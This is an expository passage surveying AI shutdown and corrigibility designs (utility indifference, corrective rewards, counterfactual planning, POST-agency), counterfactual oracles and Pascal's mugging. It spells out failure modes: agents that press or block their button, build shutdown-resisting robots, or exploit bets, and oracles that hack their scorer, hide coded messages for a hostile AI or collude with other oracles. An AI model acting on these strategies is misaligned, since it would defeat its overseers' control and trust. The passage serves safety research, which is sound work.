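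Armstrong's own version differs from the one in *Corrigibility* by adding a random event, much like the one in his miracle design. The button's signal travels along a wire that has a tiny chance of blocking it, say 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the agent changes its goal only if the signal arrives. The correction then pays an agent that receives the signal what it would have expected if the wire had blocked it. In Fallenstein's formal version, the expected utility of the first action becomes

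P(no press) × E[U_N given no press and a] + P(press) × E[U_N given a press, a blocked signal and a]

This agent uses the true probability of a press, but it acts as if the wire will block the signal every time.

That seems to stop the improbability drive. Suppose the agent buys the ticket and builds the device. If the ticket loses, the device presses the button, but the agent plans as if the signal won't arrive and the agent will carry on working with a worthless ticket. The plan is worth 99 + 0.1 = 99.1 units, less than the 100 the agent would get without the ticket, so the agent doesn't buy one.

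Fallenstein found no way to rebuild the drive if the wire is independent of everything else, but was not sure this could be proved impossible. In the three-step model, the drive fails when the state of the wire is unrelated to the lottery, because the agent then learns nothing about the ticket from the wire blocking a signal. Its odds for the lottery, and for anything else unrelated to the wire, stay correct.

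If the agent can reach the wire, the drive works again. The agent makes sure that somebody presses the button and builds a device that cuts the wire only if the ticket wins. The ticket now wins in practically all worlds where the button is pressed and the signal is blocked, so the plan is again worth 1,000,099.

### The bet with a businessperson

Even when the agent cannot tamper with the wire, it assigns wildly wrong odds to whether the wire will block the signal. Fallenstein imagines the agent offering what it considers a favorable bet to a businessperson with ten times its wealth. The agent promises to have its button pressed. If the signal gets through, the agent will give the businessperson everything it owns. If the wire blocks the signal, the businessperson will give the agent everything they own.

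Say the agent has $1 million and the businessperson $10 million. Once somebody has pressed the button, the agent counts only the case where the wire blocks the signal, so it values the bet at a gain of $10 million. The true expected change in its wealth is

−1,000,000 × (1 − 10⁻¹⁰⁰) + 10,000,000 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ = −1,000,000 + 1.1 × 10⁻⁹³ dollars

The agent's expected loss is the whole million, less a negligible amount. For the bet to be fair, the businessperson would have to stake about 10¹⁰⁰ times the agent's wealth, but the agent would have accepted a stake of one cent.

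The bet also removes the agent's indifference to its button. Suppose the bet is on whether the wire is working at noon, and is settled even if nobody presses the button. In worlds without a press, the agent uses the true odds and expects to lose its million. If q is the probability of a press, it values the bet at 10q − (1 − q) million dollars, which is positive when q is above 1/11 and highest when q is 1. So it accepts the bet and presses the button itself.

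This failure requires no tampering with the wire or false evidence, and the businessperson and the agent can see the true odds equally clearly. Anyone who knows the agent's design can offer the same bet. Keeping the agent away from its button would make the improbability drive harder to build, but an outsider could still offer a bet on the wire and press the button themselves. The agent in *Corrigibility* can be exploited in a similar way. It will bet everything, at any odds, that nobody will press its button, so an outsider who takes the other side only has to persuade the operators to press it.

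The loss falls on the people who wanted the switch. If the button gives the agent a corrected goal, the agent has no money to pursue it. If the button calls for a safe shutdown that takes resources, the agent has none left to carry it out.

### Compensation for the situation the agent is in

A different correction avoids false odds altogether. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider an agent that is to maximise a reward R up to some time and a new reward R′ afterwards. At the switch it receives a single extra payment, the corrective reward:

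C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, h)

Here h is the history so far, V*(R, h) is the most the agent could expect from R by continuing from there, and V(R′, h) is what it expects from R′. Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that the agent behaves optimally for R before the switch and for R′ after it.

The two corrections average over different worlds. In *Corrigibility*, the agent receives the average value of all the worlds where nobody presses the button, including those where it won the lottery. With a corrective reward, it receives the value of carrying on from its actual situation, which is 99 units if the ticket has lost and 1,000,099 if it has won. At the true odds, the plan with the ticket is worth 99.1 units on average, so the agent keeps its 100 and builds no device.

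The robot that hands out "over 18" wristbands at the door and later serves drinks at the bar shows how a corrective reward works. Once the robot is at the bar, someone with a wristband is worth 1 point to it. If it switches from the door to the bar with a corrective reward, the reward subtracts that point, so only its performance at the door matters before the switch. It loses an average of 1/300 of a point in penalties if it judges by appearance and 1/200 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it judges by appearance.

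The agent still plans as if no switch were coming. If its operators are certain to replace its goal tomorrow, it will still spend today's budget on a factory that pays off in ten years, and someone who knows about the switch can sell it the factory. The compensating reward C isn't stable either, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, because an agent that deleted C would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of R′, which gives the agent a small incentive to keep C. But it also gives the agent a small incentive to raise R′ before the switch. If the agent keeps a thousandth of the value, raising R′ by 10,000 units is worth 10 units to it.

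### Planning in a world where the button does nothing

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gets a similar effect by changing the model the agent plans with. The agent learns a model of the real world, and the designers then edit a copy so that pressing the stop button doesn't affect the agent's ability to act. The agent finds the best policy for this "planning world" and carries it out in the real one, where the button works. Since a press makes no difference in the planning world, the agent has no direct reason to put any effort into preventing one. Another of Holtman's designs, which lets operators update the agent's reward, behaves exactly like his earlier design that used a complicated balancing term in the reward. He prefers the edited model because a diagram of it shows people why the agent has no incentive to interfere.

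In that design, the operators type new reward functions into a terminal. An agent that assumed the terminal worked could make ten paperclips, or type in a function that awards 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points for anything. It would fight its operators for the terminal even with only a 1% chance of winning. In the edited model, the agent scores all its plans by the current function, whatever anyone types later, so it makes paperclips.

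The edit also disables the improbability drive. In the planning world, a device that presses the button after a losing ticket does nothing, so the ticket has its ordinary chance of winning. However, a version of the businessperson's bet still seems to work. The agent plans as if it will keep running after a press, so it should accept any odds on a bet that it will still be running tomorrow. An outsider could take the other side of that bet and press the button to win.

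Holtman describes other ways for the design to fail. An agent that wants paperclips might threaten people to make them help, and the threats would work better if it first blocked their access to the button. The operators then have to reach the button before the agent does. The agent's model also contains people who live in a world where the controls don't work. In simulations of the terminal design, these modelled people attack the agent because they can't correct it. The real agent could then prepare for an attack that real people, whose terminal works, have no reason to make.

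### Ignoring when shutdown comes

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under fairly standard assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes to avoid this by training agents to prefer one course of events to another only if shutdown comes at the same time in both. Under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each shutdown time is.

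Thornley's agent behaves as if it could not affect when shutdown comes. Thornley contrasts this with Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, which behave as if they were certain never to be shut down. Those agents have no incentive to preserve their ability to obey a shutdown command, and they make long-term investments even when they will almost certainly be shut down before the investments pay off. Thornley also prefers his approach to giving an agent a false belief, because the agent might discover the truth or revise its other beliefs to fit. For example, an agent certain that shutdown was impossible might invent new laws of physics to explain why.

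The agent's estimate of when it will be shut down has no effect on its choices, whether that estimate drifts or is accurate. In one of Thornley's examples, the agent can add $1 to a user's account now, or $3 one step later if it is still running. If the designers have given early and late shutdown equal weight, the agent adds up the results for the two cases. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it waits. That is sensible in the example, where early shutdown has a 1% chance. At 99% the agent would still wait, although waiting would then earn only 3 cents on average. Designers can train in other weights to make the agent act as if early shutdown had any probability they choose, but they have to choose the weights in advance.

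An agent that ignores its effect on its own shutdown can also be reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it isn't then shut down. It has a 99% chance of staying on if it works honestly, but only a 1% chance if it steals. The agent ignores this difference, and stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down, so it steals. This makes the user $3 on average, compared with $100 from honest work. Thornley's main answer is that the agent will at least let its operators shut it down and retrain it to care about theft.

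The problem of managing the news also returns. In another of Thornley's cases, the agent earns $1 in each of its first two steps whatever happens, and hears some news during the first. Half the time the news is bad, and the agent will run for a third step but earn nothing more. If the news is good, it could earn another $3 in the third step, but it has an 80% chance of being shut down first. Before hearing the news, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown for it only if the news is good, cutting the chance of shutdown to 20%. Among the worlds where the agent runs on, the robot raises its average earnings from $2.50 to $3.33, so the agent builds the robot if doing so is free. If the agent gives equal weight to the worlds where it is shut down and the worlds where it runs on, a cost of about 42 cents is enough to stop it.

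Thornley thinks this is unlikely to cause much trouble in practice. The agent has to bind itself before the news arrives, because afterwards it will not use resources to resist shutdown. Binding itself also takes resources, and he expects it to choose the method that uses the fewest, which operators would probably notice. He also argues that an agent free to rewrite its preferences could hardly do better than to shut itself down after all but the very best news, which he considers benign. Soares and colleagues took this behavior, the improbability drive again, more seriously because of what an agent that cannot reach its own button might do to provoke a shutdown.

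*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* provides some experimental support for the training method. Agents trained to be neutral about their shutdown time were significantly less likely to give something up to influence it, including in environments they had not seen in training. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to what neutrality makes an agent give up. In his example, an agent collecting coins on a grid can press a button that extends the game from two steps to five, which lets it reach more coins. A neutral agent chooses between the short and long games at random, however many coins the long game offers. Thorstad compares this agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes.

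### Treating the request as evidence

Thorstad also questions whether the agent has to be indifferent. A person's request that an AI shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. An agent that cares about people should then become more worried about rare catastrophes and may want to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

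This makes shutdown depend on the kind of estimate that utility indifference was designed to remove from the decision. Suppose the agent would gain 1 unit by carrying on and lose a million in a catastrophe, so it should stop if the chance of catastrophe is above one in a million. Before any request, it puts that chance at one in a billion. If its operators ask it to stop on one ordinary day in a hundred, a request can raise its estimate at most a hundredfold, to one in ten million, and it carries on. If they make a certain kind of urgent request on only one ordinary day in 100,000, and always make it when a catastrophe threatens, the estimate rises to about one in 10,000 and the agent stops. Thorstad suggests letting people express how strong their concern is, but an outsider who sent the agent enough false urgent requests could teach it to ignore the real ones.

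Operators need a shutdown button most when an AI is malfunctioning, and the malfunction may also affect the agent's estimates. To protect against an agent that is wrongly sure nobody will press its button, designers can make it give a press a weight of at least 1%, whatever it believes. It will then always put some effort into being able to shut down, but it will also make bad bets again, on a smaller scale. If the true chance of a press is one in a billion, a coupon that pays 100 units after a press is worth 10⁻⁷ units, and the agent will pay up to 1 unit for it.

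## An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

Unlike the agents described so far, an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. This restriction is meant to make even a very powerful system safe, but an oracle can still influence the world through the people who act on its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) tried to remove its incentive to do so with a "counterfactual oracle", which is rewarded only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer.

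### Predictions that make themselves true

When a trusted oracle forecasts that share prices will rise, investors buy and push prices up; when it forecasts a fall, they sell and push prices down. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, uses this example to show that either of two opposite forecasts can turn out correct. Researchers call the general phenomenon, in which a forecast affects what it predicts, performative prediction. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), it includes both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts.

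Sometimes every possible forecast makes itself false. In an example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), policymakers impose social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid infections above one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few infections, and a forecast of one half or less leads to many. According to Heitzig's *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (2026), economists showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it. But their proof requires the outcome to change continuously with the forecast, and in the Covid example the outcome jumps at one half.

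Other questions have several correct forecasts. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. Any of three answers, 10%, 80% or 90%, would prove correct if the oracle gave it. The oracle's choice therefore sets the startup's chances, and a reward for accuracy gives it little guidance. With a squared-error penalty, the average penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 if the true chance is 10% or 90%, and 0.16 if it is 80%. The oracle would avoid 80%, but it would have no reason to prefer likely success to likely failure. Rubi and Johannes describe a more extreme danger. The most predictable worlds may be ones in which humans are dead or controlled by a hostile superintelligence, so an oracle that makes the world easier to predict could do enormous harm.

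An oracle that ignores its own influence can also go wrong. Armstrong later simulated one that forecast a number between −5 and 5 that depended partly on the forecast itself. The oracle treated the number as independent of its forecast, and always forecast the average of the numbers it had seen. In 693 of 1,000 runs it settled on a self-confirming forecast with an average squared error of 16, though another self-confirming forecast had an error of 1. In the remaining runs it got stuck at −5. A different oracle tested 101 possible forecasts to see which scored best. It found a value that Armstrong had planted to represent cheating. That value gave perfect accuracy, so the oracle repeated it from then on.

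As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that at least one of an oracle's possible answers would lead people to release it, and that release brings the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then give that answer to any question.

### The erasure event

The counterfactual oracle answers a question about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months. Let o be its answer. Occasionally, at random, the equipment hides o from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure event, E. An automatic system then waits for the real value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If no erasure happens, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. The reward is

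R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 if it does not, and S is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if an oracle that cannot influence F gets the highest expected score by giving F's expected value. One such rule is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign. Let m be the expected value of F given that E happens, and v its variance. The oracle's expected reward is then

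P(E) × [−v − (m − o)²]

If E happens, nobody reads o, so o cannot change m or v. The oracle controls only the (m − o)² term, so it does best by answering m, the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. P(E) multiplies every answer's score equally, so it doesn't affect which answer is best, just as the probability of the miracle didn't in Armstrong's design with the wire. The oracle gains nothing from giving an answer that would get it released, because people can read the answer only when the reward is fixed at zero.

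Operators can ask several questions at once by adding up the scores, but a machine must be able to check the outcome of every question even if nobody has read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if people will test the treatment even when its answer stays hidden.

Operators can also ask harder questions if they decide in advance what they will do after an erasure. For example, to learn which research team to fund, they could commit to funding two randomly chosen teams for a year and comparing the results if the answer stays hidden. The oracle could then predict which team would do best in such comparisons. In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions, and the best entries for this design used the oracle to speed up difficult human work. For instance, it could predict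 the report a researcher would write after a year's study. If an erasure happened, the researcher would have to spend the year writing it.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. The network had to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, the companies earn base profits of 25, 24, 23, down to 0. If people read it, customers and investors react, and each company earns 70% of its base profit plus 60% of the oracle's forecast for it.

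The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error fell to zero in those but not in episodes where people read the forecast. By the formula, a perfectly trained network underestimates each profit by 30% of the base profit when people read its forecast. If it is asked about each company equally often, its mean squared error on those forecasts is about 19.

For the company with a base profit of 6, the trained oracle forecasts 6, which is correct if the forecast stays hidden. If people read it, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast of 7.8 would also be wrong if people read it, because the profit would then rise to 8.88. The self-confirming forecast is 10.5, the solution to o = 4.2 + 0.6 × o.

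An oracle rewarded for answers people had read would not necessarily stop at 10.5. It would under the rule −(F − o)², because its error there is zero. The rule 2oF − o² is also proper and differs from the first only by F². An unread answer cannot affect F², so the two rules are equivalent when nobody reads the answer. When people do read it, the second rule gives this company's oracle 8.4 × o + 0.2 × o², which grows without limit as o rises. A forecast of 100 would score 2,840 even though the actual profit would be 64.2, while the accurate forecast of 10.5 would score only 110.25.

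The experiment confirms that the reward trains the network to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. It cannot show that the design would restrain a manipulative system, because this network learned only 26 numbers and had no means of manipulating anyone.

### An answer about a world the reader is not in

If people read the forecast of 6, the profit will be 7.8. Heitzig generalizes this into an objection to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody learned its answer. People ask an oracle to read its answer, so they already know that this condition is false. If the outcome depends on what they believe after reading it, the answer describes what would happen in a situation other than theirs.

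How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Forecasters sometimes hope to prevent what they predict, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of estimating a person's risk of illness so that doctors can act in time. Those doctors need to know what would happen if nobody acted on the forecast, and the counterfactual oracle predicts exactly that. An investor deciding what to pay for the company needs the figure of 7.8. The investor could work it out privately from how the public reacts, but publishing the correction would change the profit again.

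Heitzig would instead let people react and have the oracle report a range of values. The range must stay correct whichever part of it people believe, and the oracle must report the smallest range that a fixed rule finds, so it has no choice over its answer. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption about how people react, the range runs from the value without any forecast to the self-confirming value that repeated correction would reach, which is 6 to 10.5 for the example company. The investor's answer is then true but much less precise.

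*Conditional Forecasts* instead removes the problem by having the forecaster predict what would follow from each action people might take. In the Covid example, the forecaster predicts many infections without distancing and few with it. Both predictions stay correct whatever policymakers do. This requires listing the actions through which the forecast could affect the outcome, which is easier for one government than for a stock market.

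### How often to erase

Each erasure deprives the users of one answer and gives the oracle one training example. If the oracle needs 1,000 examples, the users lose 1,000 answers however rare erasures are, but the oracle takes longer to learn when they are rarer. It needs about 10,000 questions if the erasure probability is 10%, 100,000 if it is 1%, and a trillion if it is one in a billion. The oracle must also wait for answers to be scored, which takes three months for a forecast of prices three months ahead.

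Designers can speed up early learning by training the oracle on historical data, but that data goes out of date. If users ask 10,000 questions a year and 1% of the answers stay hidden, the oracle gets only 100 new training examples a year. More frequent erasure would keep it better informed, but users would lose more answers, which is most serious when people must then do the work themselves. If 10% of answers were erased, a human researcher would have to write one in ten of the year-long research reports.

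Rare erasure also makes the oracle more sensitive to leaks, such as a tiny reward for flattering the people who read its answers. If a good forecast scores 1 unit more than a bad one, a leak of a millionth of a unit is harmless when the erasure probability is 10%. When the probability is one in a billion, the oracle expects more reward from the leak than from a good forecast, so the leak determines its answer.

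The zero reward can cause trouble if designers use it to train a learning system. The squared-error score is never above zero, so zero is the highest possible score, and the oracle would get it for every answer that people read, good or bad. The experiment avoided this because the network received no feedback in episodes where people read its answer.

### Training on randomly chosen episodes

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes a counterfactual oracle as a supervised learning system that keeps training while people use it, on randomly chosen episodes. Supervised learning adjusts a system to reduce the difference between its outputs and known correct answers. Dai's description does not mention an agent that calculates its chances of a reward. An erasure means that the current episode has become a training episode.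 The correct answer has to come from a process that the oracle's output cannot affect, so nobody may see the output until the scoring is over.

On this account, a trained network gives the answers that its past corrections have shaped it to give, so the oracle doesn't need any belief about how likely erasure is. Drift or miscalibration in an estimate of P(E) may then have no effect, though the real frequency of erasure still determines how many corrections the network receives.

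The oracle then needs to behave the same way whether or not people read its answers. Paul Christiano argued in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that random selection can ensure this. If training episodes are chosen after the system has answered, and it cannot predict the choice, it cannot tell training from use, so a system that behaves well in training must also behave well in use. Training on historical data alone gives no such guarantee, because the oracle's forecasts never affected the outcomes in that data. Rubi and Johannes point out that such an oracle might learn to predict either what will actually happen, including the effects of its forecast, or what would happen without the forecast.

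Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, showed that the design can also work without a reward function. The oracle reads a sequence of past observations in which a marker records each erasure, and predicts the next observation as if the marker had just appeared. Operators can compare this prediction with the one it makes without assuming the marker. For the company with a base profit of 6, the oracle would predict 6 with the marker and 10.5 without it. The operators can see from the gap that publishing a forecast could change the outcome.

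Dai notes that even with random selection, training might produce a system with a goal other than minimising its error in the current episode, such as minimising its error in future ones. An oracle whose goal was to minimise its total lifetime error would do best if people stopped asking it questions. Dai thought the usual training method would remove this tendency, because it would immediately correct an oracle that made today's forecast worse to make tomorrow's easier. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that far-sighted systems may be simpler or more natural for training to find, even if training doesn't reward far-sightedness.

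### Doubting an erasure, or detecting one

An oracle that does maximise expected reward loses its reason to answer well if it becomes certain that people will read its answer.

Operators could cause this without meaning to. Suppose they hide 1% of answers to routine questions but never hide an answer in an emergency, when people need it most. An oracle that recognises an emergency then has no incentive to answer accurately. Christiano proposes making the choice of which answers to hide unpredictable, and making it only after the oracle has answered. This works only if the operators accept losing some urgent answers. Christiano doubts that practical systems would ever need a cryptographic random number generator for this, but values the method as a model for extreme cases.

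An oracle that could detect erasures would answer accurately when its answer was hidden, and nobody could tell from its record how it behaved when people read its answers. In those cases its reward would be zero whether or not it manipulated its readers, so even a tiny unintended reward could determine what it told them.

If the oracle could also influence the random choice, the level of the score would matter. With the score −(F − o)² and a variance of 4, even the best forecast loses 4 points on average after an erasure, while an answer that people read earns zero. The oracle would therefore try to prevent erasures. Adding 4 to the score would make it indifferent for this question, but it would then try to cause erasures for questions with a smaller variance. Utility indifference tries to make an AI indifferent to a shutdown button in the same way, but here the right correction changes with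 every question.

### Tampering with the scorer

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that nobody can manipulate the automatic scorer. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected to this in a reply to Dai. The scorer is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, so an oracle that took control of it could get a perfect score without predicting anything. Turner considers making the scorer very hard to hack no different from locking a dangerous system in a box, since the system is still looking for ways to cause harm.

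Dai answered that the scorer can be extremely simple. It stores the oracle's number in memory and later subtracts it from a number received from elsewhere, so it offers much less to attack than a human reader does. Christiano added that training would not push the oracle towards hacking the scorer, and that the problem is part of the general one of making sure that training produces the intended goal.

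This reply seems right for a system that has never hacked anything in training, but Dai came to think that the intended goal is hard to specify. An oracle that tries to keep the scorer's reading low has a reason to hack the scorer, and one that tries to minimise the true difference between its forecast and the outcome has a reason to change the outcome. For example, if it could escape its box, it might force the company's profit to equal its forecast of 6. Designers want an oracle that minimises the true difference while acting as if it had no influence on the outcome, even when it has some. Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent, and was unsure whether training could produce one.

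### Other oracles

After an erasure, the operators still want an answer, but Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid them to ask another oracle. If the original oracle expects them to ask a second one, it will predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. For the company with a base profit of 6, the second oracle might forecast 6. Reading that forecast would raise the profit to 7.8, so the original oracle would forecast 7.8. If the operators would ask a third oracle whenever the second one's answer stayed hidden, the second would forecast 7.8 and the original 8.88. A longer chain of oracles would bring the original's forecast close to the self-confirming 10.5.

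Rubi and Johannes think operators would be tempted to break the rule, perhaps by rephrasing the question. Even a different question on the same topic can reveal part of the hidden answer. With each lapse, the oracle learns about a world that its predictions have influenced. An insurance scheme could help by compensating users whose answers are erased.

Several oracles can have the same effect even if every operator follows the rule. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which its own answer stays hidden, but people in that world still read the other one. Suppose two laboratories forecast the profit of the example company, each hides 1% of its answers independently, and people react to whichever forecast they can see. When one oracle's answer is hidden, the other's is hidden too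 only 1% of the time. If both oracles give the same forecast, it has to satisfy

o = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6 × o)

which gives about 10.4. Each laboratory has followed the design correctly, and the two oracles have still arrived almost exactly at the self-confirming forecast.

The laboratories could instead reward their oracles only when both answers are hidden, which would bring the forecast back to 6. If each laboratory hides its answers independently, both are hidden only once in 10,000 questions, so learning would be a hundred times slower. They could avoid the delay by using a shared random signal to hide both answers together, but the competing laboratories would have to agree to this, and so would everyone else with an influential oracle.

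Another idea is to ask an oracle what would happen in a world where oracles could not exist. This would remove the oracles' influence on one another, but that world might be too different from the real one for the forecasts to be useful. Rubi and Johannes also see no way to train an oracle to do this, because nobody can create training episodes in a world without oracles.

### Messages from a hostile AI

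An erasure keeps people from reading one answer, but it doesn't stop other events in the world. Dai warns that the oracle might foresee a hostile agent, such as an unaligned AI or an unfriendly government, taking control of its reward. The oracle could then shape its answer to suit that agent.

Suppose, in this exchange, that an oracle makes a forecast for two days ahead and its answer stays hidden. The next day, somebody releases a hostile AI, which takes over the world and can make the forecast come true. It does so only if the forecast contains a coded message that would have led readers to build a hostile AI at once. The oracle is rewarded in the world where nobody reads the message, and the hostile AI benefits in the world where people do. To take part, the oracle only has to want a high score, but the hostile AI has to be willing to accept a loss in its own world for the sake of a world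 that, from its point of view, never happened.

Even a very small chance of this can be enough for the oracle to include the message. Suppose the oracle forecasts a number with a variance of 4 and hides the message after the sixth decimal place, which adds at most 10⁻¹² to its expected squared error. Let q be the probability, given an erasure, that a hostile AI arises in time and rewards the oracle by making the forecast exactly right. The message then reduces the expected squared error by about 4q, so the oracle includes it unless q is below about one in four trillion. The probability of erasure cancels as before, but the oracle's behaviour now depends on its estimate of another very unlikely event, and nobody can check that estimate against experience.

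The trade can also extend to earlier oracles. If people read the message and build a hostile AI today, that AI falls within the forecasting period of an oracle that answered yesterday. Yesterday's oracle then has a reason to include a message of its own, and so does the one before it. Such a chain can start only if a hostile AI would have arisen anyway, but it can make that AI arrive sooner.

Operators can break the chain by never letting forecasting periods overlap, or by pausing oracle use after each erasure until the period ends. Short periods also help, because a hostile AI would have only minutes to take control and reward the oracle. Rounding every forecast to one decimal place would remove the hidden digits in the example, but a long written answer could still contain a message.

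Two oracles could cooperate even if no hostile AI would otherwise arise. Each includes in its answer the design of an AI that will reward the other. If people read only one answer and build the AI it describes, that AI rewards the oracle whose answer stayed hidden. An oracle that considers only the effects of its own answer has no reason to start this trade, but Armstrong showed that another oracle could draw it in by committing to reciprocate. He proposed a decision rule to prevent this. The oracle predicts what the others would do if it gave a harmless default answer, then gives its best reply to that prediction. He warned that this rule is poor for most other purposes, and that an AI that followed it would try to build a successor that did not.

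### Imagined erasures and fixed data

Recent proposals for a "Scientist AI", which would predict and explain the world without goals of its own, revive part of the idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the counterfactual oracle and suggests asking the AI how probable an event would be if its answer had no influence, for example because someone deleted it immediately. The deletion is only hypothetical, so the operators keep every answer, but they have no erased episodes to learn from or check the predictions against.

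The assumption can also contradict what the AI already knows. If its data rules out any deletion, the probability it has to calculate is undefined, and any number might seem acceptable. Armstrong's miracle design risked the same division by zero. To reduce the danger, the proposal uses a second copy of the AI to estimate whether showing people the answer would do harm. Unlike the replacement oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid, this copy doesn't change the prediction.

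*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor on a fixed set of data, without relying on a rare event. Because the data is fixed, the consequences of the predictor's answers never become a training signal, whereas a counterfactual oracle keeps learning from the outcomes of its hidden answers. A separate safeguard withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the probability of serious harm too much.

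Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that could cause serious harm despite the safeguard. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They assume that few of the predictors training could start from have this pattern, and nothing in the training rewards it. The argument covers goals that the predictor might develop by accident, but not deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. It sets requirements for preparing the data but doesn't give a finished method for meeting them.

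Their predictor can account for the effects of its own answers, so it can again face a question with several self-confirming answers. In Bengio's programme, humans currently choose between them, subject to audit. Heitzig proposes replacing that step with the range of values, so that neither the AI nor its overseers would have to choose which prediction comes true.

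## Pascal's mugging, where a stranger promises a vast reward

Unlike the trigger events in Armstrong's designs, the unlikely event in Pascal's mugging comes with a huge stake, and the stranger, not the agent or its designer, chooses how large it is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, a number far too large to write out, unless given five dollars. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that judges hypotheses by their simplicity and then acts on expected utility. Such an AI would be almost certain that the stranger was joking, but it would still pay, because 3↑↑↑↑3 multiplied by even a minute probability is an enormous number of lives. By the same reasoning, it would give up the Earth if the stranger asked.

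A person would laugh at the threat, but Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI has no common sense outside its program that could overrule the program's calculations. He would sooner doubt his own understanding of rationality than hand over the money, though he could not state the rule that would justify refusing.

### Pascal gives up his wallet

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the problem as a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at one in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, or 20,000 livres, but Pascal lowers his estimate because he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

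The mugger next claims to be a magician from the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵), and the chance that the mugger also keeps his promise, whatever its size, at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he values 2,000 happy days twice as much as 1,000. At those odds, a promise of 10¹⁶ happy days would be worth as much as the wallet. The mugger offers 10¹⁸, which is worth 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days in expectation. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

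Pascal's scepticism doesn't protect him, because the mugger asks for his probability first and sets the prize afterwards. If Pascal had answered 10⁻³⁰, the mugger could have offered 10³² days. The mugger also persuades him to assign the same probability to every possible promise, although Pascal had just lowered his odds when the mugger offered more money. Several proposed defences challenge that step.

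### Short descriptions of enormous numbers

The AI in Yudkowsky's example uses a version of Solomonoff induction, a formal form of Occam's razor. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program and gives a program of n bits a prior probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. Each extra bit halves the probability, so 20 extra bits divide it by about a million. This penalty depends only on the program's length, not on how long it runs or how large a number it produces. The AI therefore doesn't find a promise less believable just because it is larger, though it seems natural that it should.

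A short program can produce a very large number. In the notation Yudkowsky used, 3↑3 means 3³, or 27. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. If each added arrow lengthens the program by ten bits, the probability falls by a factor of about 1,000 each time, while the number grows from 27 to 7.6 trillion and then to a number with more digits than the universe has atoms.

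A reward written with a single exponent is too small to outweigh the complexity penalty. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky considers an offer to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. A full description of the mugger's home universe and motives might well take more than 332 bits, which would push the probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and make the offer worth less than one life. For an offer of a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of a googol), the same defence would need a description of more than a googol bits, although "a googolplex" takes only a couple of words. Yudkowsky thought Bostrom's 10¹⁸ days too small to show the difficulty, because he would readily give a stranger's claim to such powers a probability below 10⁻¹⁸. Bostrom's mugger could reply by raising the offer.

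### Sums that never settle

An AI with this kind of prior has a problem even if no stranger ever speaks to it. To evaluate an action, it must add up the action's probability-weighted utility under every hypothesis that a program can express, including hypotheses about muggers who never speak. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that this sum has no finite value.

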